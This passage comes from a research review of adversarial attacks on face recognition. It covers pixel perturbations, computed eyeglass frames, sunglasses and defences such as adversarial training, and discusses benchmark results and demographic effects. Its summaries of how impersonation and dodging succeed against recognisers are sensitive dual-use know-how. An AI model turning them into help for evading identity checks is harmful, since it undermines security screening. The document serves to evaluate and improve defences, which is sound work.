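| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 99.7% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Softmax-IR | 43.6 | 99.6% | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| AM-IR | 43.6 | 99.2% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CosFace-IR | 43.6 | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

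High accuracy on ordinary photos gave no real protection against small pixel changes. ArcFace and ShuffleNetV1 were equally accurate on LFW, but the median pixel change needed for impersonation was only about 60% as large for ShuffleNetV1 as for ArcFace.

Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training loss, and they recommend larger networks. Their figures support the claim about architecture for dodging but not for impersonation. Among the eight models trained with the CosFace loss, the dodging change ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across architectures, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 across five losses on one architecture. For impersonation, the change ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 across architectures and from 0.49 to 0.71 across losses. A larger network also does not always resist attacks better, since MobileFace resisted dodging better than FaceNet, which has more than 20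 times as many parameters.

Small differences in the table mean little. AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same architecture and loss formula, yet their dodging results differ by 0.11. Other training details must have caused that gap.

The thresholds also affect the comparison between dodging and impersonation. Impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 models Yang and colleagues tested, although they call it harder. They chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on LFW, and some were as low as a cosine similarity of 0.16. A low threshold makes impersonation easier, because an impostor pair's similarity has to rise less to reach it, and dodging harder, because a genuine pair's similarity has to drop more. FaceNet, the one model on which dodging was easier, had the second-highest threshold, though AM-IR, which had the highest, does not fit the pattern. Border gates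 use much stricter thresholds, at which impersonation would need larger changes than in the table and dodging smaller ones.

### What adversarial training costs

The defended models in RobFR fall into two groups. Some filter the photo before the network processes it, for example with JPEG compression. The others use adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered photos. In each round, the training software searches for the most harmful change within the budget and then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that it still assigns the photo to the right person y:

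min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

L is the training loss. Yang and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and nine search steps per photo, so training takes roughly ten times as much computation. The table shows the median change needed for dodging, in levels. The first two methods limit the Euclidean size of the change, and the last limits the largest single change.

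| Defence | Accuracy on LFW | Gradient-sign | Carlini–Wagner | Iterative, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 models) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.54–0.85 | 1.06–1.78 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.06 | 10.34 |
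| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 4.37 | 2.38 | 10.59 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 3.43 | 1.86 | 9.89 |

JPEG compression looks useful against the gradient-sign method, but against the Carlini–Wagner method it did no better than no defence, so testing only the first would have been misleading. The good result for random resizing may also overstate its protection, because a search that averages over many random versions of the photo might find smaller changes that defeat it.

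Adversarial training raised the largest per-pixel change an attack needed from between one and two levels to about ten, but it greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. A system with 91.3% accuracy gets about 520 of the 6,000 LFW pairs wrong, compared with about 24 at 99.6%. Few operators would accept that many errors to prevent an attack they may never face. The protection also carried over only partly to the Euclidean measure, where the change needed rose by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.8.

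### Certified defences

All the results so far depend on how well the tester searched for an attack. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. One approach uses the Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how fast the score can change as the image changes. If a genuine pair scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.40, no change with a Euclidean size below 0.30/K can make the match fail. According to *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), computing K exactly is intractable even for a two-layer network, and numerical estimates often take minutes per photo.

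Another approach, randomized smoothing, adds strong random noise to many copies of a photo and takes the majority decision. If at least 99% of all possible noisy copies would give the same answer, no change with a Euclidean size below 2.33σ can reverse the majority, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 levels, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.58. Spread over a 112 by 112 image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.76 levels, roughly the amount that flips a typical pair on an undefended model in RobFR. The system would have to recognise faces through very heavy noise to get this fairly small guarantee.

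### RobFace: a fixed set of test images

Searching for harmful changes takes hours for each model and requires white-box access. Zhang and Sun's test suite, RobFace, replaces the search with a fixed set of altered photos that a tester can run through any system. It covers eight kinds of change: the two pixel changes defined above, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose.

The suite was built from 6,000 pairs of photos. A single model was used to compute up to about 100 altered versions of each, from harmless to very harmful, which gave about 600,000 candidates for a change such as glasses. An optimisation program then selected between 1,251 and 3,360 images for each kind of change, with the aim of ranking five systems in the same order as a direct white-box search did.

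Across all the systems tested, RobFace's scores correlated with the direct results at 0.92 for the largest-change measure, 0.97 for Euclidean changes and between 0.90 and 0.99 for the other six kinds of change. An estimate based on the Lipschitz constant correlated much less closely, at 0.48 and 0.63 for the two pixel measures. For each kind of change, RobFace took an average of 14 seconds to 3 minutes per system, while the direct search took 19 minutes to almost 4 hours.

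The overall correlations include the five systems that the program used to select the images, so the held-out systems are a better test. Their average correlation was 0.95, but Zhang and Sun say that group had only three systems (their list of nine would leave four). With three systems, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in ten. The result is more convincing because it recurs across eight kinds of change, although always with the same few systems.

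The selection can easily go wrong. In an experiment with glasses, Zhang and Sun removed the terms that favour harmful images and clear differences between systems. The correlation was then perfect for the five systems used for tuning but −0.83 for the others, which the suite ranked almost in reverse order.

A high correlation also doesn't make the scores accurate. For changes in lighting, RobFace ranked the systems correctly, but its scores differed visibly from the direct results. A buyer could use the suite to choose between two systems but not to estimate how often either would fail. All nine systems were standard, so it is unclear whether the suite would correctly rank an adversarially trained one.

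Developers can also train on a public test. Zhang and Sun did this with one system, and its score on the glasses images rose from 0 to 0.98. When they selected images again with a different random seed, the score fell to 0.52. About half the gain was therefore specific to the published images. The rest probably reflects a real improvement, since training on the test is a form of adversarial training.

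### Attacks on an unfamiliar model

Most attackers don't have the parameters of the system they want to fool. For the black-box tests in RobFR, Yang and colleagues allowed a change of up to 8 levels, several times what the white-box attacks needed. They computed the changes on each of the 15 models and tried them on the others. Changes carried over best between models with similar architectures or training losses, and small networks were the easiest to fool. Changes computed on FaceNet, which has an unusual architecture and loss, carried over worst.

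Yang and colleagues also sent altered photos to two commercial services without knowing how the services worked. Microsoft's gave the wrong answer in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's was fooled less often, but the researchers still judged it too unreliable for security use. They had set the match threshold for each service to maximize accuracy on LFW, so a customer with a stricter threshold would have seen fewer successful impersonations and more successful dodging. Both services may have changed in the years since.

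*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested defences against attacks of this kind. The researchers used a public ArcFace model to compute changes, which they applied to good-quality photos similar to those in visa applications. The entrants did not know which four attacks the final test would include. Two were gradient methods, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The other two were crude and visible: one drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupted the most significant bits of the pixel values. The table gives each system's equal error rate for dodging. This is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

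| Entry and defence | Unaltered | SI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | Grid of lines | Corrupted bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma, blurring | 4.1% | 6.5% | 11.7% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Gradient Ascent, image restoration | 12.9% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| SaeidUCC, adversarial training | 39.2% | 39.8% | 39.7% | 42.8% | 55.5% |

Team-Roma, the winner, blurred each photo slightly before recognition. Some of its advantage may have come from using FaceNet, which differs from the ArcFace model used to generate the attacks. Gradient Ascent used the same type of architecture that ArcFace had in RobFR. Tremoço and colleagues did not test either system without its defence, so the effect of the blurring is hard to isolate.

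The adversarially trained system came last mainly because it was already wrong on 39% of unaltered photos, where guessing would give 50%. The computed changes raised its error rate by only about half a percentage point. Its poor accuracy on unaltered photos is an extreme case of the loss seen in RobFR, though bad training of the network may have contributed as much as the defence.

For every entry, the black grid did more damage than the gradient methods. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change may therefore not need gradient methods, and a defence against fine noise helps little when something covers part of the face.

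Dodging succeeded more often than impersonation on three of the four systems entered (Gradient Ascent had two similar entries), which seems to contradict the white-box results in RobFR. The thresholds may explain part of the difference. Transfer may also matter, because a direction computed on another model is only approximately right. An attacker can dodge by pushing the embedding in almost any direction away from the reference, but to impersonate someone they must push it towards that particular person.

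The competition had a separate track for software that detects altered photos. The winning detector missed 0.2% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. If one photo in 10,000 were altered, the detector would wrongly flag about 350 clean photos for each altered one it caught. NIST, which could run such tests on commercial algorithms at scale, does not explicitly cover adversarial changes in its evaluations, according to Tremoço and colleagues.

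### Edits that change the face

Recent work has moved from fine noise to edits that alter the face itself, such as making the person look slightly older or changing the lighting. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses an image generator to produce harmful edits of this kind and trains the recogniser on them, along with ordinary photos and photos that also carry fine pixel noise.

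The researchers measured the share of genuine pairs (two photos of the same person) that still matched after one was edited, at a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1%. With their own editing method, BoundStyle, at full strength, an undefended ResNet matched 39.5% of the LFW pairs and a defended one matched 50.7%, so about half of these attacks still succeeded against the defended model. With DiffPrivate, an older method not used to train the defence, the defence raised the share from 33.8% to 47.2%.

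Unlike the adversarially trained models in RobFR, the defended networks lost no accuracy on unedited images. At a false match rate of 1%, ResNet matched 99.5% of unedited LFW pairs, compared with 99.1% before the defense. But the test had only 216 LFW pairs, so the difference is a single pair, and a border gate would need a far lower false match rate. The main tests also didn't measure resistance to pixel noise alone, so they don't show that developers can now get the protection RobFR measured without losing accuracy.

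The defence worked much better when the attacker didn't know about it. With the strongest DiffPrivate edits, an undefended RepVGG network matched 38.0% of the LFW pairs. The defended version matched 88.9% when the attacker had computed the edits on the undefended network, but only 50.0% when they were computed on the defended one. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it will greatly overstate how well it works.

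### Whether people would notice

Papers in this field often call the changes imperceptible, but few check this with people. Yang and colleagues assume the changes are imperceptible because the budget is small. That is reasonable for the white-box results, where the budget is one or two levels. It is much less certain for the transfer tests, where the budget is 8 levels, since noise is easier to see on smooth skin than in hair.

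Shapira and colleagues did test people, but with edited faces rather than pixel noise. They asked 181 participants whether the two photos in each pair showed the same person. The table compares the participants' accuracy on genuine pairs with the average accuracy of seven undefended networks.

| Strength of BoundStyle edit | People | Software, LFW | Software, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
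| 1 | 65% | 93% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 86% | 73% |
| 2 | 48% | 74% | 60% |
| 3 | 33% | 46% | 37% |

At every edit strength, the software recognised more of the edited faces than the participants did. The strongest edits made the person look like someone else, so the software is hardly at fault for rejecting those faces. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that human accuracy falls substantially at the top setting and describe that setting as a stress test.

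With DiffPrivate at full strength, people still recognised 47% of the faces, while the software recognised 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds fine pixel noise along with the visible edit, which would explain why the software did worse than people.

### Compression, cameras and access

Image filters can weaken attacks that rely on fine noise, such as DiffPrivate. When Shapira and colleagues applied JPEG compression and similar filters to photos altered with DiffPrivate, the share that an undefended ResNet matched rose by up to 31.5 percentage points. For BoundStyle, which makes broad changes to the face, the filters raised it by at most 6 points. DiffPrivate also transferred less well to other networks. The SwinT network matched 49% of LFW pairs when the attacker had computed the changes on SwinT itself, but 90% to 97% when the changes came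 from networks of another type.

The attacker did not account for these filters. In RobFR, the Carlini–Wagner search did account for JPEG compression, and the compression gave no protection. Compression therefore works more reliably against attackers who don't plan for it. The results from Microsoft's service also suggest that some changes survive whatever cropping and resizing a company applies.

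None of these studies photographed a printed or on-screen copy of an altered photo. Shapira and colleagues place this outside their scope and note that camera sampling errors make pixel-level changes hard to reproduce in the physical world. A camera blends neighbouring pixels, adds noise and adjusts the exposure, so a pattern of one or two levels seems unlikely to survive.

An attacker also needs a way to alter the file. This is easy when people upload their own photos, for example to a social network or a bank that checks identities online. At a border gate or in front of a police camera, the operator takes the picture, so the person photographed cannot alter the pixels unless someone has broken into the system. The stored reference photo may be more vulnerable if applicants can submit their own digital image. For live cameras, the small changes in these benchmarks are better evidence of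 how the networks work than of how often an attack would succeed.

### Cloaking photos for privacy

Some people use the same mathematics to protect themselves, with cloaking tools that add a small perturbation to a photo before it is posted online, so that a company that collects faces can't link it to other pictures of that person. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FaceCloak, which computes one reusable pattern for each person. In searches of a gallery of celebrity photos, another photo of the same person failed to come first about 81% of the time, averaged over six recognition models. Yahn and colleagues compare FaceCloak with older tools at a nominal budget of 8 levels, but it can change selected pixels, including those around the eyes, nose and mouth, by up to 32, so part of its lead may come from the larger budget.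 They judged image quality with automatic metrics.

An 81% success rate per photo protects a person poorly over time. If the failures were independent, the chance that ten cloaked photos would all escape recognition would be about 12%. The owner also can't update a photo that others have already copied, while the company can switch to a better recogniser at any time. For example, later recognition models could identify people despite the cloaks added by Fawkes, a well-known tool from 2020. Shapira and colleagues' defence has a similar effect on newer tools, because the hardened networks still recognise many faces disguised with generated edits.

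## Glasses: ordinary frames and frames designed to deceive

Glasses can make face recognition fail by accident or by design. An ordinary pair hides part of the face around the eyes, as a mask does around the mouth. An attacker can also compute colours for a frame that make the software mistake the wearer for someone else. The camera photographs the frame along with the face, so the attack might work at a border gate or a shop door, where the attacker has no access to the image file.

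### Sunglasses in the laboratory

The AR Face Database, which Martinez and Benavente released in 1998, was for many years a standard test of recognizing covered faces. *Face Recognition using Optimal Representation Ensemble* (2011) describes the conventional set-up. The system learns from eight clear photos of each of 100 people, then must identify the same people in six photos with sunglasses and six with scarves.

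In 2009, John Wright and colleagues used the database to test sparse representation, which treats a new photo y as a mixture of stored photos plus an error image:

y = A x + e

The columns of A are the stored photos of everyone enrolled in the system, x holds the photos' weights, and e holds the part of the new picture that the weighted photos don't reproduce. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values in x and e, which favours solutions that use few photos and treat few pixels as damaged. Ideally, the right person's photos get most of the weight and the sunglasses end up in e. The method identified 87% of people in sunglasses and 59.5% in scarves, which cover more of the face. When the researchers divided each picture into blocks and combined the blocks' results by voting, the figures rose to 97.5% for sunglasses and 93.5% for scarves.

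Those results are weak evidence of how well a method would work on a street camera. The system already had photos of all 100 people, and everyone wore the same model of sunglasses, as Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. A method could therefore do well by learning what one pair looks like. The method in *Structured Occlusion Coding for Robust Face Recognition* (2015) did learn what the coverings looked like, using photos of ten people from the database. Some researchers covered faces with a picture of a baboon instead of a real object. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (2020) criticises the field's test sets for being small, lacking variety and having no standard protocol.

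Early neural networks had trouble with the AR sunglasses. *On Recognizing Occluded Faces in the Wild* (Erakın, Demir and Ekenel, 2021) cites a study in which the VGGFace network recognised only 30% to 35% of the people wearing them. The set-up differed from Wright's, so the result does not show that the older method was better.

### Spectacles on one face or on both

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition*, built a test set called MeGlass from web photos of 1,710 people. They used two photos of each person with glasses and two without, and focused on thick black frames because they considered the effect of thin frames tiny. The table gives the false non-match rates (FNMR) of a network trained on 5 million ordinary photos. The threshold was set separately for each row to give the false match rate (FMR) at the top of the column.

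| Photos compared | FMR 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither with glasses | 3.9% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Both with glasses | 5.9% | 13.5% | 30.8% |
| One with, one without | 11.9% | 25.3% | 40.7% |
| All of these together | 21.8% | 39.8% | 58.6% |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, since people put their glasses on and take them off. Its error rates are higher than those of any single type of pair. An average of the other rows cannot be that high, so the shared threshold must cause the difference. The network gives two strangers higher similarity scores when both wear heavy frames, so the threshold has to rise to keep them apart. The higher threshold then rejects people who wear glasses in only one of their two photos.

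The simplified model from the section on masks reproduces this. If glasses add a shared component of length 0.3 to an embedding, two strangers who score 0.35 without glasses score 0.40 when both wear them. Two photos of one person that score 0.40 without glasses score 0.38 if the person wears glasses in only one. The strangers now score higher than the genuine pair, so no single threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

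Guo and colleagues then drew glasses of four shapes on copies of the training photos. They compared the resulting network with one trained with the same loss on the original photos alone. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, adding the glasses lowered the FNMR for all pairs together from 34.3% to 20.1%. For pairs with glasses in one photo, the FNMR fell only from 23.1% to 19.6%, and for pairs with glasses in both it rose slightly, from 12.1% to 12.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the network rating different people in glasses as less similar. Accuracy on photos without glasses hardly changed.

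Software can also erase the glasses before the comparison. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) reports that this lowered the FNMR from 40.7% to 34.6% on a mixture of photos with and without glasses, again at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. In 1,335 of 1,710 pairs, erasing the glasses brought the embedding closer to that of a real photo without them. *Unsupervised Eyeglasses Removal in the Wild* (2019) also reports a benefit in a test that combined the two difficult cases: genuine pairs with glasses in one photo and impostor pairs with glasses in both.

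### Worn sunglasses and drawn ones

Erakın and colleagues collected photos of 181 celebrities and politicians for their Real World Occluded Faces set. It has 4,627 photos of people in sunglasses, 678 in masks and 6,421 with neither. The researchers also drew black blocks over the eyes in uncovered photos. In the sunglasses test, five networks searched a gallery with three photos of each of 161 people. The table shows how often three of the networks ranked the right person first, and the best network's equal error rate in verification.

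| Photo | ArcFace, 100 layers | MobileFaceNet | VGGFace2 | Equal error rate, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 1.1% |
| Block drawn over the eyes | 98.3% | 83.1% | 75.7% | 2.4% |
| Real sunglasses | 86.6% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 8.8% |

For ArcFace, real sunglasses caused about eight times as many wrong identifications as drawn blocks. A separate test of masks gave a similar result, with 99.0% correct for drawn masks and 85.3% for real ones. Erakın and colleagues suggest that drawn coverings are easier because they have the same texture and cover the same area on every face. *OCFR 2022* (2022) describes a later competition with more varied drawings, including sunglasses, carnival masks and books, but software still added them to existing photos.

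The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers drew the blocks onto the uncovered photos, so pose and lighting stayed the same, while the photos with real sunglasses were taken on other occasions. Also, before checking the photos by hand, they kept an uncovered photo only if its similarity to a reference photo of the same person was above 0.5, but a covered one if it was above 0.2. The higher threshold removed many difficult photos from the uncovered set, and so from the set with drawn blocks too.

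Tian and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison using the old AR photos. They matched each person's smiling photo against one with real sunglasses and against a neutral one to which an app had added sunglasses. Scores were lower with the real sunglasses, possibly because of bright reflections on the lenses. Some of the gap that Erakın and colleagues found is therefore probably real, and tests with drawn coverings, including NIST's tests of masks, may understate the effect of real ones.

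### Sunglasses in a blurred picture

In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues used the app to add sunglasses to 15,088 good-quality photos of white women and men. They searched for 575 people of each sex in a gallery of older photos and counted how often a stranger outranked the right person. They call this rate FPIR, although everyone they searched for was in the gallery.

| Change to the photo | Errors, women | Errors, men |
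|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 | 0 |
| Strong blur | 1 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 | 9 |

These results, converted from percentages, are for the recogniser AdaFace. ArcFace made no errors with either change alone, but with both it made 21 errors on women and 5 on men. Sunglasses lowered scores about as much as an obvious blur, even though a photo of someone wearing them can look sharp to an investigator.

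Together, the two effects lower the scores by roughly the sum of their separate losses, but they cause more errors than the sum of their separate errors. In most searches, the right person's score is far enough above the nearest stranger's to stay highest after one loss. Both losses together erase that lead in many more searches. A police picture from a shop camera may well have both problems, and the much larger gallery of a police search would add further errors.

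Adding photos of people in sunglasses to the training data reduced errors. Only about 116,000 of the roughly 4 million photos in WebFace4M, a popular training collection, show dark sunglasses. Tian and colleagues trained networks on a smaller selection and raised the share of photos with sunglasses from zero to 23%. The error rate for women in sunglasses fell by 43% with real photos and by 57% with computer-generated ones, and the networks identified every man. Accuracy on five ordinary tests stayed almost the same.

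### What the lenses hide

Dark lenses hide the eyes, which are among the most distinctive parts of the face. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) compared networks given the whole face with one given only the area around the eyes, using the Real World Occluded Faces photos. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Sunglasses reduced AUC from 0.888 to 0.791 for the eye network, and from 0.941 to 0.891 for a whole-face network adapted to the task.

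Combining the eye region with the whole face at fixed weights gave 0.895 on sunglasses. Learning the weights gave no clear improvement. Some systems built to cope with masks rely more heavily on the eyes, but recognizing a person in sunglasses requires relying on them less.

Sunglasses make faces harder to recognize partly because they create a mismatch with gallery photos taken without them. When Tian and colleagues added sunglasses to every gallery photo as well, they recovered about 29% of the lost separation between the right person and the nearest stranger for women, and 36% to 38% for men. The eyes were still hidden, so at least that much of the loss came from the mismatch. The rest includes the effects of hidden features and differences between styles of sunglasses.

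Face recognition networks can also use the frame itself as a feature. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, glasses took up 0.38% of the picture area on average but 1.4% of the 1% of pixels that mattered most to the networks. This is weak evidence about frames, because the software that labelled the pixels may have counted the eyes behind the lenses as glasses.

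Glasses may also disturb alignment. If a dark lens or a reflection makes the software locate the eyes incorrectly, the whole face is slightly misaligned, including the parts the glasses do not cover. The experiments above do not separate this effect from the others.

The United States has banned glasses in passport and visa photos since 2016, with rare medical exceptions. This keeps frames out of the reference photo, so the system cannot falsely match two strangers because both are wearing glasses. But a traveller who keeps glasses on at the gate is then wearing them in only one of the two photos, the mismatch that raised the false non-match rate from 8.5% to 25.3% in MeGlass. NIST's mask tests did not isolate the effect of glasses, so they cannot show how much better current commercial algorithms handle them.

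### Frames with computed colours

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, tested whether someone could fool a recogniser by wearing specially coloured frames. With full knowledge of the network, they searched for colours that lowered the probability it gave to the wearer (dodging) or raised the probability it gave to a chosen target (impersonation). They used many photos of the wearer so that the colours would still work despite small changes in pose.

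Three of the researchers wore the frames. The networks were classifiers that assigned every face to one of a fixed list of people, 10 in one network and 143 in the other, whereas most current systems compare embeddings with a threshold. The table shows the share of photos in which each attempt succeeded. In the last column, success also required the network to give the target a probability above 0.85 or 0.90, which about 92% of ordinary photos would still meet.

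| People on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, while the success of impersonation depended on the wearer and the target. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each comes from 30 to 50 similar photos of one person in one session. The experiment amounts to six attempts at impersonation, and two failed completely once the network applied a threshold. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues did not test whether bystanders would find the frames suspicious.

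Frames of the normal size, about 6% of the picture, did not fool the smaller network in any photo of wearer C, who needed frames that covered 10%. C was the only person on the list who wore glasses in the training photos. The researchers suspect that the network had learned from those photos to associate glasses with C, so putting on another pair made C more recognisable.

The same paper suggests that tiny pixel changes might not survive a camera. When the researchers could alter the whole face in the image file, they fooled the network every time with an average change of 1.7 levels out of 255. But printing and scanning a pattern altered it by an average of 22.9 levels, far more than those changes. A frame can carry much larger changes because people expect glasses to have a colour.

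Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without knowing how it worked internally. They trained it to recognise ten people and added the frames to the image files digitally, so nobody wore them. All four impersonations succeeded, and the average number of queries needed ranged from 25 to 134. A limit on queries would have to be very strict to prevent such attacks, though a real customer's list would be much longer than ten people.

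### FaceSec: what the attacker knows

*FaceSec* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested five recognition systems, comparing frames with pixel noise of up to 8 levels over the whole image, stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20% of the picture, and a face mask with a coarse grid of colours. The researchers added all four digitally and varied whether the attacker knew the system's architecture, its training data, both or neither. Without full knowledge, the attacker relied on attacks transferring from substitute models.

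The table gives average success rates over the five systems, each of which had to assign a photo to one of 100 known people.

| Change | Dodging, no knowledge | Dodging, architecture known | Dodging, full knowledge | Impersonation, no knowledge | Impersonation, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 76% | 91% | 98% | 16% | 97% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 55% | 99% | 1% | 82% |
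| Stickers | 2% | 40% | 97% | 0% | 80% |
| Face mask | 28% | 68% | 100% | 1% | 82% |

An attacker's knowledge of the system affected the success of frames far more than that of pixel noise. An attacker who knew everything about the system almost always dodged recognition with frames, while one who knew nothing succeeded 11% of the time. Knowing only the training data raised that rate to just 13%. Impersonation with frames almost never worked without knowledge of the system. These results are more reassuring for operators who keep their model secret than for those who use a public one.

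Frames also worked less well when many people shared a pattern. With one pattern for 20 faces, the average success rate for dodging with full knowledge fell from 99% to 20%. For masks, which have more room for a pattern, it fell only to 71%.

Tong and colleagues also tested verification, the task that most of the other benchmarks measure. They used 100 genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and a threshold that gave an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Attackers with no knowledge of the system used frames to dodge VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%, much more often than in the tests with a fixed list. The researchers conclude that verification systems are more vulnerable. The difference may also arise because dodging is easier in verification, where a photo only has to score too low against the reference, whereas dodging a classifier requires somebody else on its list to score higher. Impersonation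 with worn objects rarely succeeded more than 10% of the time when attackers lacked full knowledge of the system.

Adversarial training, in which the researchers retrained the classifiers on faces with computed rectangular patches, helped against some coverings but not others. VGGFace then correctly identified more than 70% of people with frames or stickers, but masks still defeated four of the five systems more than 70% of the time. Against FaceNet, masks succeeded only 24% of the time, while frames and stickers remained more effective. At a staffed gate, asking people to take off their glasses would deal with both ordinary and crafted frames.

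### Separating the covering from the pattern

A crafted frame does two things at once. It covers part of the face, as any frame does, and it adds a computed pattern. To tell the effects apart, a tester needs photos of the same people under the same conditions with no glasses, with a plain frame of the same shape and with the crafted frame. For dodging, the two effects are then:

effect of covering = FNMR(plain frame) − FNMR(no glasses)

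effect of pattern = FNMR(crafted frame) − FNMR(plain frame)

If a system rejected 5% of a person's photos without glasses, 20% with a plain frame and 95% with one designed to deceive it, covering part of the face would account for 15 percentage points of the increase and the pattern for the other 75. Testing a fourth condition, a frame with random colours, would show whether the pattern has to be computed or any bright frame would have the same effect.

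Sharif and colleagues did not test a plain frame. Their baseline photos showed the wearers without glasses, so the dodging rates of 80% to 100% combine the effect of wearing frames with that of the adversarial pattern. Covering and colour alone may sometimes be enough to cause errors. Randomly coloured glasses made Face++ misidentify people in several photos, so the researchers moved on to testing impersonation on that service.

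FaceSec has no plain frame either, but its attacks made without knowledge of the system are a rough substitute. These frames covered the same pixels with equally strong colours, and classifiers still recognised 89% of people. Covering, odd colours and the systems' ordinary errors therefore explain at most about 11 percentage points together, and knowledge of the system explains the other 88. The limit is much looser for verification. The frames that dodged VGGFace 79% of the time may have done so mostly by covering the eyes, or because the pattern transferred well. Tong and colleagues also count any pair the system rejects as a success, including pairs it would have rejected without the frame.

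The pattern matters most for impersonation. A plain frame may make a person unrecognisable, but there is no particular reason it would make them look like one chosen person out of 143. Wearers A and C passed for their targets in every photo, even with a threshold, almost certainly because of the computed colours.

More recent research has started to include such comparisons. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face paint instead of glasses and compared computed patterns with random ones. They then took 1,120 photos of 20 volunteers, many more people than in the 2016 experiment. In one simulation, a pattern computed on a FaceNet model cut that model's accuracy to 3.7%, but another network still recognised 83.1% of the faces. The paint worked less well on real people than in the simulations, so FaceSec's digital frames may also work less well when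 someone wears them.

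## Whether perturbations affect some groups more than others

A system that makes equally few errors on two groups in ordinary photos may fail far more often on one of them when the photos are perturbed. Few researchers have tested this, because most study either attacks or demographic differences. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) surveys both subjects, but in separate sections, and calls for methods that measure robustness and bias together.

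### Distance to the threshold

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, show how perturbations can affect one group more than another. In their toy example, a classifier labels every point correctly, but 70% of one group's points and only 30% of the other's lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change would push them across. Accuracy on unperturbed data can't reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how far each point is from the boundary.

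In face verification, the boundary is the threshold. Suppose two groups have these invented scores and the threshold is 0.40:

- Group A, genuine: 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.54, 0.49, 0.47, 0.46, 0.42, 0.36
- Group A, impostor: 0.41, 0.22, 0.18, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, −0.01, −0.04
- Group B, genuine: 0.84, 0.80, 0.76, 0.73, 0.70, 0.67, 0.63, 0.58, 0.53, 0.36
- Group B, impostor: 0.41, 0.37, 0.34, 0.33, 0.31, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.06

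Both groups have an FMR and an FNMR of 10%. The table shows the share of pairs the system would get wrong if an attacker could move any score by a fixed amount, down for dodging and up for impersonation.

| Change in score | Dodging, A | Dodging, B | Impersonation, A | Impersonation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
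| 0.20 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 70% |

People in group A can dodge recognition more easily, and people in group B are easier to impersonate. The threshold also affects both risks. If the operator raised group B's threshold to 0.50, a change of 0.10 would let only 10% of the group's impostors through but would let 30% of its members dodge recognition.

An attacker changes pixels, not scores, so distance is only half of the explanation. For small changes, the noise needed is roughly:

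noise needed = |score − threshold| / change in score per level of noise

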